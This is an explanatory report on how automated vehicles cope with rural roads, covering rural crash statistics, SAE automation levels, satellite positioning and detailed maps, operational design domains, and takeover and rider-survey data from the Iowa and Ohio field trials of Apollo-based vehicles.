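# Automated vehicles on rural roads with poor markings, signs and coverage, and how drivers used to automation cope there

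## What rural roads demand of an automated vehicle and its driver

In automated driving, hardware and software do some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. Companies and universities have developed and tested most of this technology in cities and suburbs and on motorways, where the lines are usually bright, the signs are current and the mobile signal is strong. Rural roads tend to have fainter lines, more outdated signs and a weaker signal, and some have no lines at all.

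Using automation on rural roads raises two concerns. The vehicle may fail on a road unlike the ones its developers built it for. For example, it may follow a tar seam because the painted line has worn away, or keep to a speed limit from a sign that no longer applies. The driver, after months of letting the vehicle do the work, may also not be ready to take over when it fails. Each problem is less dangerous alone, because drivers stay alert when a system makes frequent mistakes, and inattention does little harm while the system works. The greater concern is a system that performs well enough on the motorway to earn a driver's trust and is then used on a county road at the end of the trip.

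### The roads

Rural roads make up 68% of the lane-miles in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *ITS for Rural Areas* (ITS stands for intelligent transportation systems). In 2024 they accounted for 31% of the miles travelled but 41% of the deaths, or 16,006 people out of 39,254, according to *Rural/Urban Traffic Fatalities* (2026), a fact sheet from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. That is 1.56 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, against 1.01 in urban areas. The gap has narrowed since 2015, when the rates were 1.92 and 0.81, because the rural rate fell and the urban rate rose. Deaths on all American roads fell again in 2025, to 36,640 on NHTSA's early estimate, reported in CCJ's *Traffic fatalities trend down in 2025*.

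The American category of "rural" includes long stretches of Interstate, which are among the easiest roads for an automated vehicle. British statisticians count motorways separately, which makes their figures more useful here. In the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025), rural roads other than motorways had 45% of the traffic in 2024 and 60% of the deaths, while motorways had 21% of the traffic and 6% of the deaths. Dividing deaths by distance gives about 6.3 deaths per billion vehicle miles on rural roads, 4.7 on urban roads and 1.3 on motorways, so rural roads were nearly five times as deadly per mile as motorways. Across the European Union, rural roads had 53% of road deaths in 2024, according to European Commission figures in The Brussels Times' *EU road deaths drop slightly in 2025* (2026).

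Interstates make up 1% of American public road miles but carry 26% of all travel, according to the Federal Highway Administration's survey *Our Nation's Highways 2026*. A company could therefore automate a quarter of the country's driving with a system that doesn't work on the other 99% of its public road miles.

Rural deaths are also more likely to result from roadway departures, crashes in which a vehicle crosses an edge line or a centre line or leaves the road altogether. These crashes accounted for about 64% of rural deaths and 36% of urban ones in 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation, and the shares for 2024 are almost identical. The department's list of causes includes speeding into sharp curves, bad weather and poor visibility at night, but 61% of rural deaths happen on straight sections, according to Carney (2023), in *Automated Vehicles in Rural America*. Lane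 keeping, which automatically steers a vehicle to hold it in its lane, ought to prevent roadway departures. However, it usually relies on a camera that detects the painted lines, and many of the roads where it could save the most lives have the least paint for the camera to detect.

Rural traffic is fast, and the roads are dark at night. Roads with limits of 55 mph or more accounted for 72% of rural road deaths in 2024 and 28% of urban ones, according to *Fatality Facts 2024 Urban/rural comparison* (2026) by IIHS, an American road safety institute. NHTSA found that 88% of people who died in the dark on rural roads died where there was no lighting, compared with 36% in urban areas.

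According to FHWA's *Public Road Length* (2025), 1,160,489 of 2,825,017 rural road miles, or 41%, are unpaved. The share is 54% for rural local roads and 4% for urban roads. These shares of road length overstate how often a vehicle will meet gravel, because few people drive most of those miles, but a household at the end of a gravel road will meet it often. Water and traffic leave unpaved roads with ruts, potholes, loose stone, dust and crosswise ripples called washboards, according to an FHWA brief for the local bodies that maintain them.

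Rural intersections often have no signals, and those on quieter roads may also lack the markings and signs that busier roads have. IIHS attributes 17% of rural deaths to intersections, half the urban share. *Seeking solutions to the unique challenges of AVs on rural roads*, an undated article from CCAT, a university research centre, gives a much higher figure for Minnesota, with about 65% of fatal or serious crashes at rural intersections. That figure includes serious injuries, but it is still hard to reconcile with the national one.

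The traffic is also more mixed. Carney lists horse-drawn buggies, combine harvesters and 18-wheel lorries, which all move at different speeds. Animals are another hazard. Idaho's transport department installed a radar system on a two-lane road to detect animals and warn drivers, who slowed by 0.7 to 4.4 mph. The U.S. Department of Transportation estimates that the system costs $60,000 for every 250 metres and needs replacing every ten years. That is too expensive for counties to install along all their roads, so the vehicle or its driver has to spot the animals.

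Help is also farther away after a crash. Rural Americans travel an average of 17.8 miles for health care, compared with 8.1 miles for urban residents. Among drivers killed in rural crashes in 2024, 67% died at the scene, compared with 50% in urban crashes. Slower emergency response could explain the difference, but so could more violent crashes at higher speeds, and NHTSA's figures cannot separate the two effects.

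### Who is driving

The usual scale of vehicle automation comes from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, and is based on how driving is divided between person and machine. *Implications of automated vehicles for physical road environment* (Tengilimoglu, Carsten and Wadud, 2022) describes its six levels, numbered 0 to 5. At Level 0 the person does everything. At Level 1 a system either steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both, but the driver must watch the road for hazards throughout. From Level 3 upwards an automated driving system does all the driving while it is switched on. A person in a Level 3 vehicle may stop watching the road but must take over when the system signals. A Level 4 vehicle needs nobody to take over, because it can bring itself to a safe stop, but it still works only within set limits. A Level 5 vehicle has no such limits and could drive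 anywhere a person could.

Most of the systems that private motorists use today are Level 2, or partial automation. The level specifies who must act when something goes wrong, not how skilled the system is. A Level 2 car may well steer itself down a lane that a Level 4 taxi would not enter, because the Level 2 car has a driver to correct it.

The industry has followed two routes up this scale, which the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, calls "something everywhere" and "everything somewhere". Traditional carmakers have mostly taken the first, gradually adding assistance to cars that people drive on all roads. This brings assistance to rural roads at once, but relies on the driver to step in when it fails. Companies such as Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, have taken the second, removing the driver from the start within a small area and then enlarging it. Their services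 will reach rural roads late, if fares ever justify it.

### One vehicle, step by step

A car might be driving itself at 55 mph along a two-lane county road at dusk. The centre line has worn thin and there is no edge line. A harvester is moving slowly some way ahead, and beyond it the road bends into a wood. Many times a second, the car's software senses the surroundings, works out where the car is, predicts what other road users will do, plans a path, and controls the steering, brakes and motor to follow it. Developers divide these tasks differently, and some now train a single neural network to do most of them, but every design has to perform them all.

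Automated vehicles sense the road with cameras, usually alongside radar and sometimes lidar, which measures distance by laser. A camera detects a painted line by its contrast with the surface, which faded paint, glare and snow reduce, and gravel roads have no painted lines. Cameras also read signs and signals. Carney points out that a camera can fix on the wrong traffic light at a junction, or miss the right one behind a tall lorry. Equipment at the junction that broadcasts the state of the lights would be more accurate, but small rural authorities can barely afford to maintain their roads. Radar and lidar do not depend on paint and should both detect the harvester, but neither can read a speed limit. Training data matters as much as hardware, because a network trained mostly on city streets has a training-data gap for hedges, ditches and horses.

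The car must also work out where it is, which it can do in two ways. It can measure its position relative to what its sensors detect, such as a line 0.8 m to the left, or it can find its coordinates and look them up on an onboard, centimetre-level map of lanes, signs and speed limits. The second method is attractive on rural roads because it doesn't need painted markings, but it depends on satellites and usually on the mobile network.

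A satellite receiver calculates its position from the travel times of radio signals. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own orbit. The receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive, multiplies that delay by the speed of light to get a distance, and solves for the point that fits all the distances. It needs at least four satellites because it must solve for its own clock error as well as its three coordinates. Light travels 30 cm in a billionth of a second, so small timing errors cause large distance errors. Varying signal delays in the upper atmosphere and slight errors in the satellites' clocks and orbits leave an ordinary receiver wrong by one to several metres.

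A correction signal removes most of this error. A base station whose exact position is known calculates how far off the satellite signals are at that moment and sends the result to nearby vehicles, often over the mobile network. The station's and the car's errors nearly match because their signals come from the same satellites through nearly the same air, so the car's receiver can cancel them. The most precise version, real-time kinematic positioning (RTK), also measures the phase of the radio wave, which is about 19 cm long, and reduces the error to centimetres.

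Lane widths show why the centimetres matter. Put a car 2.0 m wide in the centre of a lane 3.6 m wide. The space on each side is

(3.6 m − 2.0 m) ÷ 2 = 0.8 m.

If a car has 0.8 m to spare on each side when centred in its lane, a sideways position error of 0.1 m still leaves 0.7 m. An error of 1 m can put the car 0.2 m over the line while the software computes that it is centred. Many country roads are narrower, and in a 3.0 m lane the car has only 0.5 m to spare on each side even with no position error.

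CCAT describes University of Minnesota tests of satellite positioning on real roads. On rural roads under open sky, a receiver with two antennas and real-time correction usually picked up more than 20 satellites and gave positions accurate to better than 0.1 m, which was enough to steer by. Where trees or buildings stood close to the road, it lost all satellites several times. The two-antenna equipment is also expensive, although a cheaper single antenna proved reliable on rural roads with some open sky. For the car in this example, satellite positioning would work well across the fields but might drop out at the bend in the wood.

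Carney notes that someone must update the map whenever the road changes or crews paint new lines, and that a vehicle that relies on such a map cannot run where nobody has made one. Positioning accurate to ten centimetres does not help much if the map predates a new junction. The network that carries the correction signal is also often weakest on the roads that lack paint, so satellite positioning cannot fully replace painted lines everywhere.

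The car must then predict where the harvester will be in five seconds and whether it will turn into a field. If the harvester is doing 15 mph, the car is gaining on it at 40 mph, or about 18 metres a second, and closes a 150-metre gap in a little over eight seconds. Lane lines help prediction because vehicles mostly stay between them. On a road without a centre line, people drive down the middle and move over when they meet, and software that assumes lanes will treat an oncoming pickup as a head-on threat. A detailed map can mark field entrances and driveways. The mobile network could in principle add warnings of roadworks and floods, but somebody has to issue them. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, 69% of the rural agencies in a 2023 federal survey gave travellers no real-time information.

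Planning turns the predictions into a path and a speed. The software needs the speed limit, from a sign or the map, and advance warning of the bend. To overtake the harvester, it also needs to know whether overtaking is legal, which a driver learns from a broken or solid centre line. If the paint has worn away and the map doesn't include this information, the cautious plan is to stay behind the harvester, possibly for miles. That is safe enough in itself, but it may tempt drivers behind to overtake dangerously.

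Vehicle control depends little on lines, signs or satellites, but heavily on the road surface. Loose stone lengthens braking distances, and ruts pull at the wheels. At 55 mph there is also little room for steering error. The car covers 24.6 metres a second, so if it points one degree away from the line of a straight road, it drifts sideways at 0.43 metres a second and uses up the 0.8 m margin in under two seconds.

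Accounts of how much of this outside help a vehicle needs have changed. Tengilimoglu and colleagues describe the automated vehicles of their time as able in principle to run on sensors and software without outside communications, but heavily dependent in practice on particular road environments. They observe that people adapt well when markings and signs are missing. A year later, Carney wrote that newer systems relied less on painted lines and that their future need for connectivity was an open research question. Both accounts are now out of date on what vehicles can do. The list of inputs has dated less, because a system that manages without painted lines still has to get the same information from somewhere else.

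### Where the system's limits end

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a developer has designed a system to work, including road type, speed, weather, time of day and sometimes a boundary on a map. The domain of a system for motorway queues might be divided roads with clear lines and no pedestrians, below a certain speed. The developer makes no claim that the system is safe outside its domain.

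On a motorway, the domain normally ends at a fixed place, such as an exit, which the map can show well ahead. On rural roads, it more often ends where conditions change. A road can be inside the domain in June and outside it in January, when snow covers the lines, or it can leave the domain halfway along because the county couldn't afford to paint the rest. The vehicle then has to detect the limit on arrival, using the same sensors that these conditions impair. The next step depends on the level of automation, and there are three arrangements.

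Under partial automation, the supervising driver must be ready to take over at any moment. The system may sound a warning or release the steering, but it may also keep following the wrong edge without warning because its software has not detected an error. In the example above, the driver has less than two seconds to notice the error and respond, which is plenty for someone with eyes on the road and hands on the wheel but very little for anyone else. Carmakers therefore add driver monitoring, which uses a camera or steering-wheel sensor to check whether the driver is attentive.

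At Level 3 the driver may look away from the road until the system requests a takeover, which means the driver must resume control. This works only if the request comes early enough. How many seconds people need is a matter for experiment, but if the system allows ten, a car at 55 mph travels about 246 metres in that time, so the system must recognise the end of its domain at least that far ahead. It can do that for a motorway exit on a map, but hardly for an edge line that stops just over the brow of a hill. Tengilimoglu and colleagues also raise the case of a driver who does not respond, perhaps because they are asleep. They report that regulators had approved rules for Level 3 while that question was still in dispute, and that some carmakers had announced they would skip the level. Legal responsibility for the driving at such a moment varies by country, and Britain passed an Act on it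 in 2024.

A Level 4 vehicle must bring itself to a safe stop, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. On a motorway, this may mean pulling onto the hard shoulder. Several of the studies that Tengilimoglu and colleagues reviewed say that a vehicle should avoid stopping in its lane if possible, partly because many vehicles could reach the same limit together and block the road. A country road may have nowhere else to stop. The verge may be soft or drop into a ditch, and a stationary car just past a bend on an unlit 55 mph road is a hazard to the next driver. Driverless fleets often use remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere sends the vehicle advice or permission to proceed, but this needs a mobile signal. Without one, the vehicle stays where it stopped until someone comes to retrieve it.

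## Two field trials on rural routes in Iowa and Ohio

Between 2021 and 2024, research teams in Iowa and Ohio drove automated vehicles around fixed rural routes and published records of when a human took over and, in most cases, why. Both teams used the same free driving software, a detailed map and a safety driver. They chose that software years ago, and some developers now do without a detailed map, so the trials do not show how well the best current vehicles perform. Their results are still among the few public records of how much help an automated vehicle needed on gravel, on unmarked paving and at country junctions.

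### The Iowa shuttle

The University of Iowa's Driving Safety Research Institute made 80 drives between November 2021 and May 2023 in a Ford Transit shuttle bus with lidar, radar, cameras and a satellite receiver. The federal government paid for the $7 million project, according to the project's website, *Automated Driving Systems (ADS) for Rural America*. The bus followed a 47-mile loop through Iowa City and the small towns of Hills, Riverside and Kalona. The loop included a divided highway, two-lane highways with 55 mph traffic, town streets, a paved road with no markings and a gravel road. The bus stopped at a shopping centre, a community centre, a casino and a library.

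The Iowa shuttle could reach 65 mph, so it could mix with ordinary rural traffic. Most rural trials of the period used much slower vehicles. Carney lists shuttles with top speeds of 15 mph in Yellowstone National Park and 10 mph at the Wright Brothers memorial in North Carolina, and a service in Grand Rapids, Minnesota, that ran at up to 35 mph.

Omar Ahmad, the institute's deputy director, said in the Great Plains Center for Agricultural Health's podcast *What's Happening with Automated Driving Systems on Rural Roadways* (2025) that companies such as Google and Tesla would never let a public university study how their technology worked. The team therefore used the Chinese company Baidu's open-source program Apollo, which he considered the best available in 2019.

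Apollo drove the shuttle along a path stored in a detailed map. Satellite positioning with a correction signal located the shuttle on this map, and an inertial sensor, which measures the vehicle's movements, filled short gaps in the satellite signal. Lidar and radar detected other vehicles and people so Apollo could adjust the shuttle's speed and path to avoid them. The University of Iowa said during the project that the company Mandli had made the map by driving the loop in a van with nine cameras, two lidars and pavement scanners.

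Three staff rode in the shuttle: a safety driver, a co-pilot who logged each takeover, and a research assistant who looked after the passengers. Every drive covered the whole loop, and the safety driver handled whatever the automation could not yet do. The team added abilities in six phases:

1. divided highways (November 2021);
2. two-lane highways and slip roads (March 2022);
3. towns, with their stop signs and traffic lights (July 2022);
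4. unmarked and gravel roads (October 2022);
5. radio messages from a second vehicle that stood in for a stopped school bus (January 2023);
6. parking, and with it nearly the entire route (April and May 2023).

Some of the work was basic, such as raising the speed limit in Apollo's code, which was 22.5 metres a second (about 50 mph). Ahmad recalled that on the divided highway other vehicles kept overtaking the shuttle and cutting in, and it slowed for each one until it was doing about 35 mph. The engineers raised the limit to about 67 mph, but first had to find and change every other setting that depended on the old value.

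### Unmarked paving and gravel

The unmarked paved road, Sharon Center Road, was easier than the team had expected. Carney's *Phase 4 (Unmarked Roads) Evaluation Report* explains that Apollo steered by the map and not by painted lines, so the shuttle could drive short, straight stretches in the first phase. However, the 45 mph limit was too fast for the curves and for a hill that hid the road beyond it. The engineers put virtual speed-limit signs into the map before the curves, and later lowered the speed for the hill as well. By Phase 4, the shuttle drove 99% of the miles on this road under automation. The safety driver took over once, when the shuttle and a tractor with a wide load were approaching a narrow bridge at the same time.

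On gravel, the shuttle needed a different path as well as a different speed. People drive down the middle to avoid the loose stone and soft edges, but software written for paved roads always keeps to the right. Ahmad warned that in bad weather the loose edge could pull a vehicle off the road. The engineers therefore shifted the shuttle's path in the map about 18 inches (46 cm) to the left.

The shuttle still had to move back for oncoming vehicles. Apollo could "nudge" it sideways around an obstacle, and the team hoped it would do the same for them. However, the lidar did not detect oncoming vehicles far enough ahead to leave much time. Two vehicles approaching each other at 40 mph each get 36 metres closer every second.

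The shuttle drove 99% of the gravel miles under automation in Phase 4, but it met oncoming vehicles only twice in ten drives. It passed an articulated lorry without help. The safety driver took over when it met a pickup on an S-bend on a hill, in glare. Two encounters are too few to show whether the shuttle could safely share a gravel road.

In both cases the engineers supplied the local knowledge by editing the map. The software could not recognise a soft edge or a hidden dip and adjust its driving. The same shuttle would have needed similar edits for every other road in the county.

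### 259 takeovers in 20 drives

By Phase 6, the shuttle drove itself for 96% to 100% of each trip. Carney reports in *Phase 6 (Parking Areas/Full Route) Evaluation Report* that safety drivers still took over 259 times in 20 drives, which is about 13 times per drive, or once every 3.7 miles. The table combines some of her smaller categories.

| Reason for takeover | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Turning with other vehicles approaching | 52 | 20% |
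| Unsafe lane change | 32 | 12% |
| Parked vehicle in the lane | 27 | 10% |
| Traffic lights (stopping, wrong response, yellow or flashing yellow) | 26 | 10% |
| Parking | 20 | 8% |
| Pedestrians, cyclists, buggies and similar road users | 16 | 6% |
| Abrupt braking for no known reason | 15 | 6% |
| Stopping in the middle of an intersection during a turn | 13 | 5% |
| Crossing the right lane boundary or the centre line | 6 | 2% |
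| Travel on the gravel road | 1 | under 1% |
| All other reasons | 51 | 20% |

Only one takeover was for driving on gravel, and six were for crossing a line. Most of the others involved traffic, parked vehicles or signals. There was only one gravel takeover partly because that road was quiet, but the lack of painted lines on the unmarked sections also caused little trouble, since the vehicles relied on the map instead.

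The shuttle could edge around a parked vehicle that stuck out slightly into its lane, but it could not leave the lane to pass one that blocked it. It also could not reverse. For parallel parking, the engineers mapped the parking space as a short extra lane, which the shuttle entered by changing lanes. This worked on 14 of the 20 drives, when the neighbouring spaces were also empty.

The shuttle coped with many road users that developers seldom meet in city tests. While driving itself, it encountered 37 horse-drawn buggies and 26 pieces of farm equipment, as well as 32 bicycles and 109 pedestrians. It was less reliable with things that fitted no category. When a tractor raised a cloud of dust, Apollo treated the dust as an obstacle, and the shuttle braked and steered slightly to avoid it. When a turkey ran across the gravel road on another drive, the lidar detected it but Apollo did not classify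 it, and the shuttle apparently neither braked nor steered.

### Turning onto a 55 mph highway

Turning while other vehicles approached caused the most takeovers. The hardest example was the left turn onto Highway 22, where the shuttle had to wait at a stop sign for a gap in 55 mph traffic that did not have to stop. It completed the turn under automation on 10 of the 20 drives in Phase 6, compared with 4 of 10 in Phase 4. It also joined Highway 6 unaided on 10 of the 20 drives, and turned right onto Highway 1 from Sharon Center Road on 13. At the six four-way stops on the loop, where all traffic has to stop, it succeeded on 112 of 120 attempts.

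Carney explains in her Phase 6 report that the lidar sometimes detected an approaching vehicle too late for the turn to be completed safely.

A short calculation shows how large the problem is. Suppose that the shuttle needs a gap of 7.5 seconds, which is about what American road designers allow for a car turning left onto a two-lane road. In that time, a car at 55 mph covers

24.6 m/s × 7.5 s ≈ 184 m.

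The shuttle must therefore detect a car at least 184 metres away before it pulls out. Carney does not give the lidar's useful range, but the Ohio team tested the same version of Apollo on a track. It detected ordinary cars at about 50 metres and large objects such as truck trailers at only about 25 metres, according to DriveOhio's *Ohio Rural Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Project Final Evaluation Report* (2024). If the approaching vehicle is travelling at 55 mph, those ranges give about two seconds' warning of a car and one second's warning of a truck. A car detected at 50 metres would have to be travelling at less than 15 mph to give the shuttle 7.5 seconds' warning.

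The Iowa shuttle's sensors were arranged differently, so the Ohio ranges may not apply to it exactly. But it would need nearly four times the Ohio range to meet the requirement, and a bus that pulls away slowly needs a longer gap than a car. The Ohio figure for trucks also fits Ahmad's account in *The University of Iowa’s Driving Safety Research Institute research opens up autonomous driving* (Neuhauser, 2025) that safety drivers had to step in at many rural intersections because the system had failed to identify even large trucks at 55 to 60 mph.

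Faster computing would not have solved this. Carney reports that processing the lidar data usually took under a tenth of a second but sometimes longer at busy intersections. In a tenth of a second, a car at 55 mph covers about 2.5 metres, a small part of the roughly 130 metres missing.

The shuttle's slow procedure at stop signs caused a separate problem. Apollo stopped it for five seconds and then moved it forward slowly for another five while checking for traffic. The longer this took, the more likely another driver was to enter the intersection out of turn. The engineers cut each stage to three seconds before Phase 4, but this did not extend the range of the sensors.

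### Drive 73

The shuttle's dependence on satellite positioning caused its worst steering error of Phase 6. On the night of 3 May 2023, in clear weather and almost no wind, the shuttle set out from Riverside on Drive 73. Its satellite position began to degrade on Highway 1. The co-pilot's screen showed the receiver's estimate of its own error rising as the satellite indicator changed from green to yellow.

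The automation kept steering along the centre of the lane on the map, but its position estimate was increasingly wrong. The shuttle drifted gradually to the right, crossed the lane boundary and hit the rumble strips. The safety driver switched off the automation twice to steer back to the centre, and then drove manually until the position estimate recovered. The shuttle still drove 46.17 of that trip's 48.09 miles (96%) under automation, the lowest share of the 20 drives.

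The shuttle left its lane on Highway 1 even though the lines were clearly visible, because its steering relied on something else. A camera on the shuttle measured its distance from the lines throughout. Carney used those measurements to document the drift, but the automation did not steer by them. This problem differs from the usual concern about rural roads, which is that a vehicle relies on lane markings where there are none.

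The mobile network is a plausible cause of the failure, because correction signals often travel over it and losing them could produce this kind of drift. After Drive 73, the team received and installed a T-Mobile modem to replace the Verizon modem it had used for Drives 67 and 68. The timing suggests that the team was already having trouble with its mobile equipment. However, Carney does not say that the modem or the network caused the degradation, and the shuttle drove about 99% of each of Drives 69 to 72 under automation, after the last drive for which she mentions the Verizon modem. The published evidence also does not rule out blocked satellites or a fault in the receiver.

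The canopy at the Riverside casino is a clearer case because the obstruction was overhead. The inertial sensor compensated briefly, but the position estimate became less accurate the longer the shuttle stayed underneath. On one drive the shuttle missed a point on its programmed route and could not park, and on another it drove past the parking space.

On Drive 73 the screen showed the receiver's error estimate, but the estimate did not make the automation hand over control. Ice caused a similar problem. Ahmad told the Great Plains Center for Agricultural Health that on one wintry day the shuttle passed its safety checks, and within 20 minutes ice had blocked the lidar. The software could not detect the ice, and the shuttle began to behave strangely. In Ohio, until engineers added their own checks, the driver of the first test car could switch on the automation when nearly all of its components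 were out of action.

### Three routes near Athens, Ohio

DriveOhio, part of the state's transport department, led the Ohio project. From mid-2023 to the end of February 2024, teams from Ohio University and the Transportation Research Center, a vehicle-testing organisation, drove two Ford Transit vans and a Chrysler Pacifica on three routes around Athens, in the south-east of the state. The vans ran the same version of Apollo as the Iowa shuttle, and each had a driver and two assistants.

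| Route | Length | Main features | Automated miles | Manual miles | Share automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 13.0 miles | Parts of Athens, roundabouts, narrow unmarked roads | 995 | 470 | 67.9% |
| Red | 20.7 miles | Hills, curves, trees, patchy mobile signal | 1,032 | 504 | 67.2% |
| Green | 8.4 miles | Country roads with good markings and few intersections | 585 | 237 | 71.2% |

The vans covered 3,822 miles, 68.3% of them under automation. Drivers were most comfortable on the Green Route, the most rural of the three. The problem there was that other motorists, used to driving above the limit, queued behind a van that kept to it. On the Blue Route, traffic and pedestrians in Athens led to more disengagements. Rural roads were therefore not always harder for these vans than town streets, and a quiet, well-marked road with a clear view of the sky was about the easiest place they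 drove.

DriveOhio counted 726 disengagements, including every time a van switched from automated to manual driving, whether the driver or the system started it. Of the 331 runs, 249 used automation for at least part of the way, and only three of those had no disengagement. Many disengagements lasted a few seconds, and some occurred because the system had failed to switch back on properly.

The reasons for the disengagements are harder to establish. Drivers often recorded "Unknown" or "Other", and 229 of the logged events had no reason recorded. A single run of the Red Route on 19 September 2023 had 12 disengagements in 29 minutes. The crew logged oscillation three times, a van over the centre line on a right-hand curve, a van over the white line, a tug on the wheel, and oncoming traffic close to the centre. They recorded what they felt or saw, but not whether the map, the position or the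 steering software was at fault.

Students at Youngstown State University examined 502 disengagements and recorded an intersection at 29% of them, a downtown street at 20%, a left turn at 18% and a positioning problem at 9%, with some events in several categories. They drew no conclusions about cause. Their data came mainly from the Pacifica on the Blue Route, which had the most intersections and town traffic, so the low figure for positioning does not apply to the hills.

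On the Red Route, positioning was a much larger problem. To stay in its lane reliably, a van needed its horizontal position to within 0.5 metres. Hills, ravines and trees interrupted the satellite signals, and some stretches had poor mobile coverage for the correction signal. When a van strayed too far from its intended path, the driver had to take over. DriveOhio lists these deviations among the most common kinds of disengagement, along with failures to detect objects and the behaviour of other road users. Unlike the Iowa report on Drive 73, it explicitly lists loss of the mobile signal as a cause.

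The Transportation Research Center tried a cheaper receiver that could use all four global satellite systems and take corrections from a satellite instead of the mobile network. It improved reception, but the engineers had not yet built it into the automated vans. Better corrections cannot help when trees or hillsides block signals from the positioning satellites. For the same reason, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026), in its summary of the later tests in Minnesota, recommends using other methods alongside satellite positioning.

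### Errors in the map

The Ohio vans took their speed limits from the map, so they drove at the wrong speed where the map had the wrong limit. Before using the automation, crews drove each route manually and compared the map with what they saw. On the Red Route they found three places where the map had the wrong speed limit and suggested limits of 45, 35 and 35 mph. They also found that the map listed traffic lights at a junction that had a stop sign. At some other intersections, the map did not show the road dividing, so the vans failed to signal their turns.

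Some of the changes corrected errors in the map, but others replaced a correct limit with a more sensible speed. On the Green Route, the crews lowered the map's limit from 55 to 45 mph on a steep climb with several driveways and poor visibility. Ohio University asked for a second map of the Red Route because its drivers were uncomfortable at the posted limits. These changes had the same purpose as Iowa's virtual signs. A rural speed limit is often a maximum for the whole road, and people slow down for bends even without a sign. A vehicle that takes its speed from the limit needs someone to set a sensible speed in the map for each bend.

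The crews also could not adjust the system while it was running. If they met roadworks, a pothole or heavy traffic, their only option was to take over.

### Reconciling the Ohio totals

A DriveOhio press release on the Transportation Research Center's website gives different totals. It reports 331 trips, more than 5,000 miles and nearly 3,000 automated miles, with disengagements on about 75% of trips.

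The extra miles probably come from an earlier stage. Before the Athens trial, the Transportation Research Center drove a Ford Fusion with different software on five short routes near Marysville, covering 1,233.5 miles in 277 runs. Adding these to the 3,822 miles near Athens gives 5,055.5. The Fusion drove about 300 miles under automation, which would bring the automated total to about 2,900. The press release seems to combine the mileage of both stages with the number of runs from Athens alone, since the two stages together had 608 runs.

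The 75% figure understates how often automated runs had a disengagement. It divides the 246 runs with a disengagement by all 331 runs, including 82 that a person drove throughout, usually to check the map or because the system needed repairs. Among the 249 runs with any automation, the share was 99%. A reader of the press release could reasonably conclude that a quarter of the automated runs had no disengagement, when only three of them did.

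### Why the percentage of automated miles is misleading

Iowa's shuttle and Ohio's vans had almost the same rate of disengagement from automation. Iowa's rate was one every 3.7 miles, and Ohio's was one every 3.6, with 726 disengagements in 2,611 automated miles. Iowa's shuttle drove about 98.7% of its Phase 6 miles under automation, compared with 68.3% for Ohio's vans, mainly because the Ohio total includes runs that people chose to drive manually.

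Even this comparison is rough, because the Ohio trial counted some brief system faults that the Iowa trial might not have. DriveOhio's report gives an average of 1.34 miles between disengagements, which does not match its totals. The figure may be an average of the rates for individual runs, which would count a short run with many problems as much as a long one with few.

Short takeovers also barely change the percentage, even when they are critical to safety. In Phase 6, Iowa's safety drivers drove about 12 miles manually across 259 takeovers, an average of about 75 metres each. A driver may need only a few metres to stop the shuttle from pulling out in front of a lorry, which could prevent a fatal crash. Long, easy stretches of highway count for more in the percentage than a difficult junction, which covers only a hundred metres or so.

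Iowa recorded no crashes or other safety-critical events in Phase 6, and Ohio had no safety incidents near Athens. These results are for automated vehicles supervised by trained staff. In Ohio, eye-tracking glasses confirmed that the Pacifica's drivers were highly attentive. The records don't show how many of Iowa's 52 takeovers during turns would, without a driver, have ended in a collision, made the other vehicle brake, or been harmless.

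Some takeovers were unnecessary. Jay Wilhelm, an engineer at Ohio University, says in the DriveOhio press release that drivers were sometimes more cautious than the situation required, and that they disengaged the automation less as they learned to trust it. The crews needed about 40 hours to become comfortable with it. The number of takeovers therefore depends partly on the driver, and if it falls over several months, the software may have improved or the driver may have become more tolerant of it.

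The safety driver also decided when to use the automation. In Iowa, drivers switched it on only when they considered conditions safe. During Ohio's earlier runs near Marysville, they had to turn it off whenever another vehicle, a cyclist or a pedestrian was present. By Phase 6, the Iowa team had already driven the same 47-mile loop 60 times and corrected the map after each phase. Its results therefore show how the shuttle performed on a familiar route, which is a much easier test than driving in an unfamiliar county.

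### The riders

The 39 people who rode the shuttle in Phase 6 were all 65 or older and completed surveys before and after the trip. The table gives the percentage who agreed with each statement, using figures from Carney's report.

| Statement about highly automated vehicles | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| They are reliable | 64% | 85% |
| I can trust them | 64% | 64% |
| They are safer than manually driven vehicles | 39% | 26% |
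| I would trust one on an interstate or highway | 82% | 95% |
| I would trust one on city streets | 67% | 82% |
| I would trust one on gravel roads | 56% | 80% |
| I would trust one to respond to traffic lights and signs | 75% | 100% |
| I would trust one to parallel park | 92% | 67% |

Carney's 2023 article, citing the project's final evaluation, reports that general trust among the shuttle's riders rose from 50% to 71%. Phase 6 alone showed no such rise. With only 39 riders, one person changes a percentage by almost three points, so the smaller differences mean little.

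The rise in trust on gravel is large enough to take seriously, and it came after the riders had watched the shuttle drive a gravel road well. The result for traffic lights is more troubling because every rider who answered trusted the vehicle with lights and signs after the trip, although safety drivers had taken over 26 times at signals during those 20 drives. In some cases the shuttle had started to move on red or had failed to stop. A safety driver always corrected these errors, so the riders' trust may reflect the driver as much as the software. Their lower opinion of parallel parking shows that they did notice some weaknesses.

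Riders also rated their anxiety from 0 to 10 at nine places on the loop, and the average was 0.8. The highest averages, about 1.2, came just after the turn onto Highway 22 and the merge onto Highway 218, where the shuttle met fast traffic. Riders were more anxious after these manoeuvres than on gravel or unmarked paving, and the automation also had the most trouble with these manoeuvres.

These riders were not the people who most needed the service. All but two had a driving licence, all but two had access to a vehicle, and none used a wheelchair. Neuhauser reports that another participant, a wheelchair user, wanted one of the vehicles immediately. She told a university webinar that people like her were stuck in rural areas unless they could find someone to drive them.

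### The Iowa team's view in 2025

Two years after the last drive, Ahmad told the Great Plains Center for Agricultural Health that automated vehicles had great potential but were "not ready for prime time". He thought they might be ready with a safety driver who had learned the system's limitations. In an article the same month, Neuhauser reported that Ahmad still listed missing or worn markings among the main difficulties, along with fast cross traffic.

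Ahmad's concern about markings seems to conflict with Phase 4, in which the shuttle drove itself for 99% of unmarked miles. This is probably because the shuttle managed those roads only after engineers had mapped and adjusted them, while Ahmad was speaking of automated vehicles more generally. He also based his assessment on software he chose in 2019, so it is stronger evidence about the problems rural roads pose than about how well the newest systems handle them.

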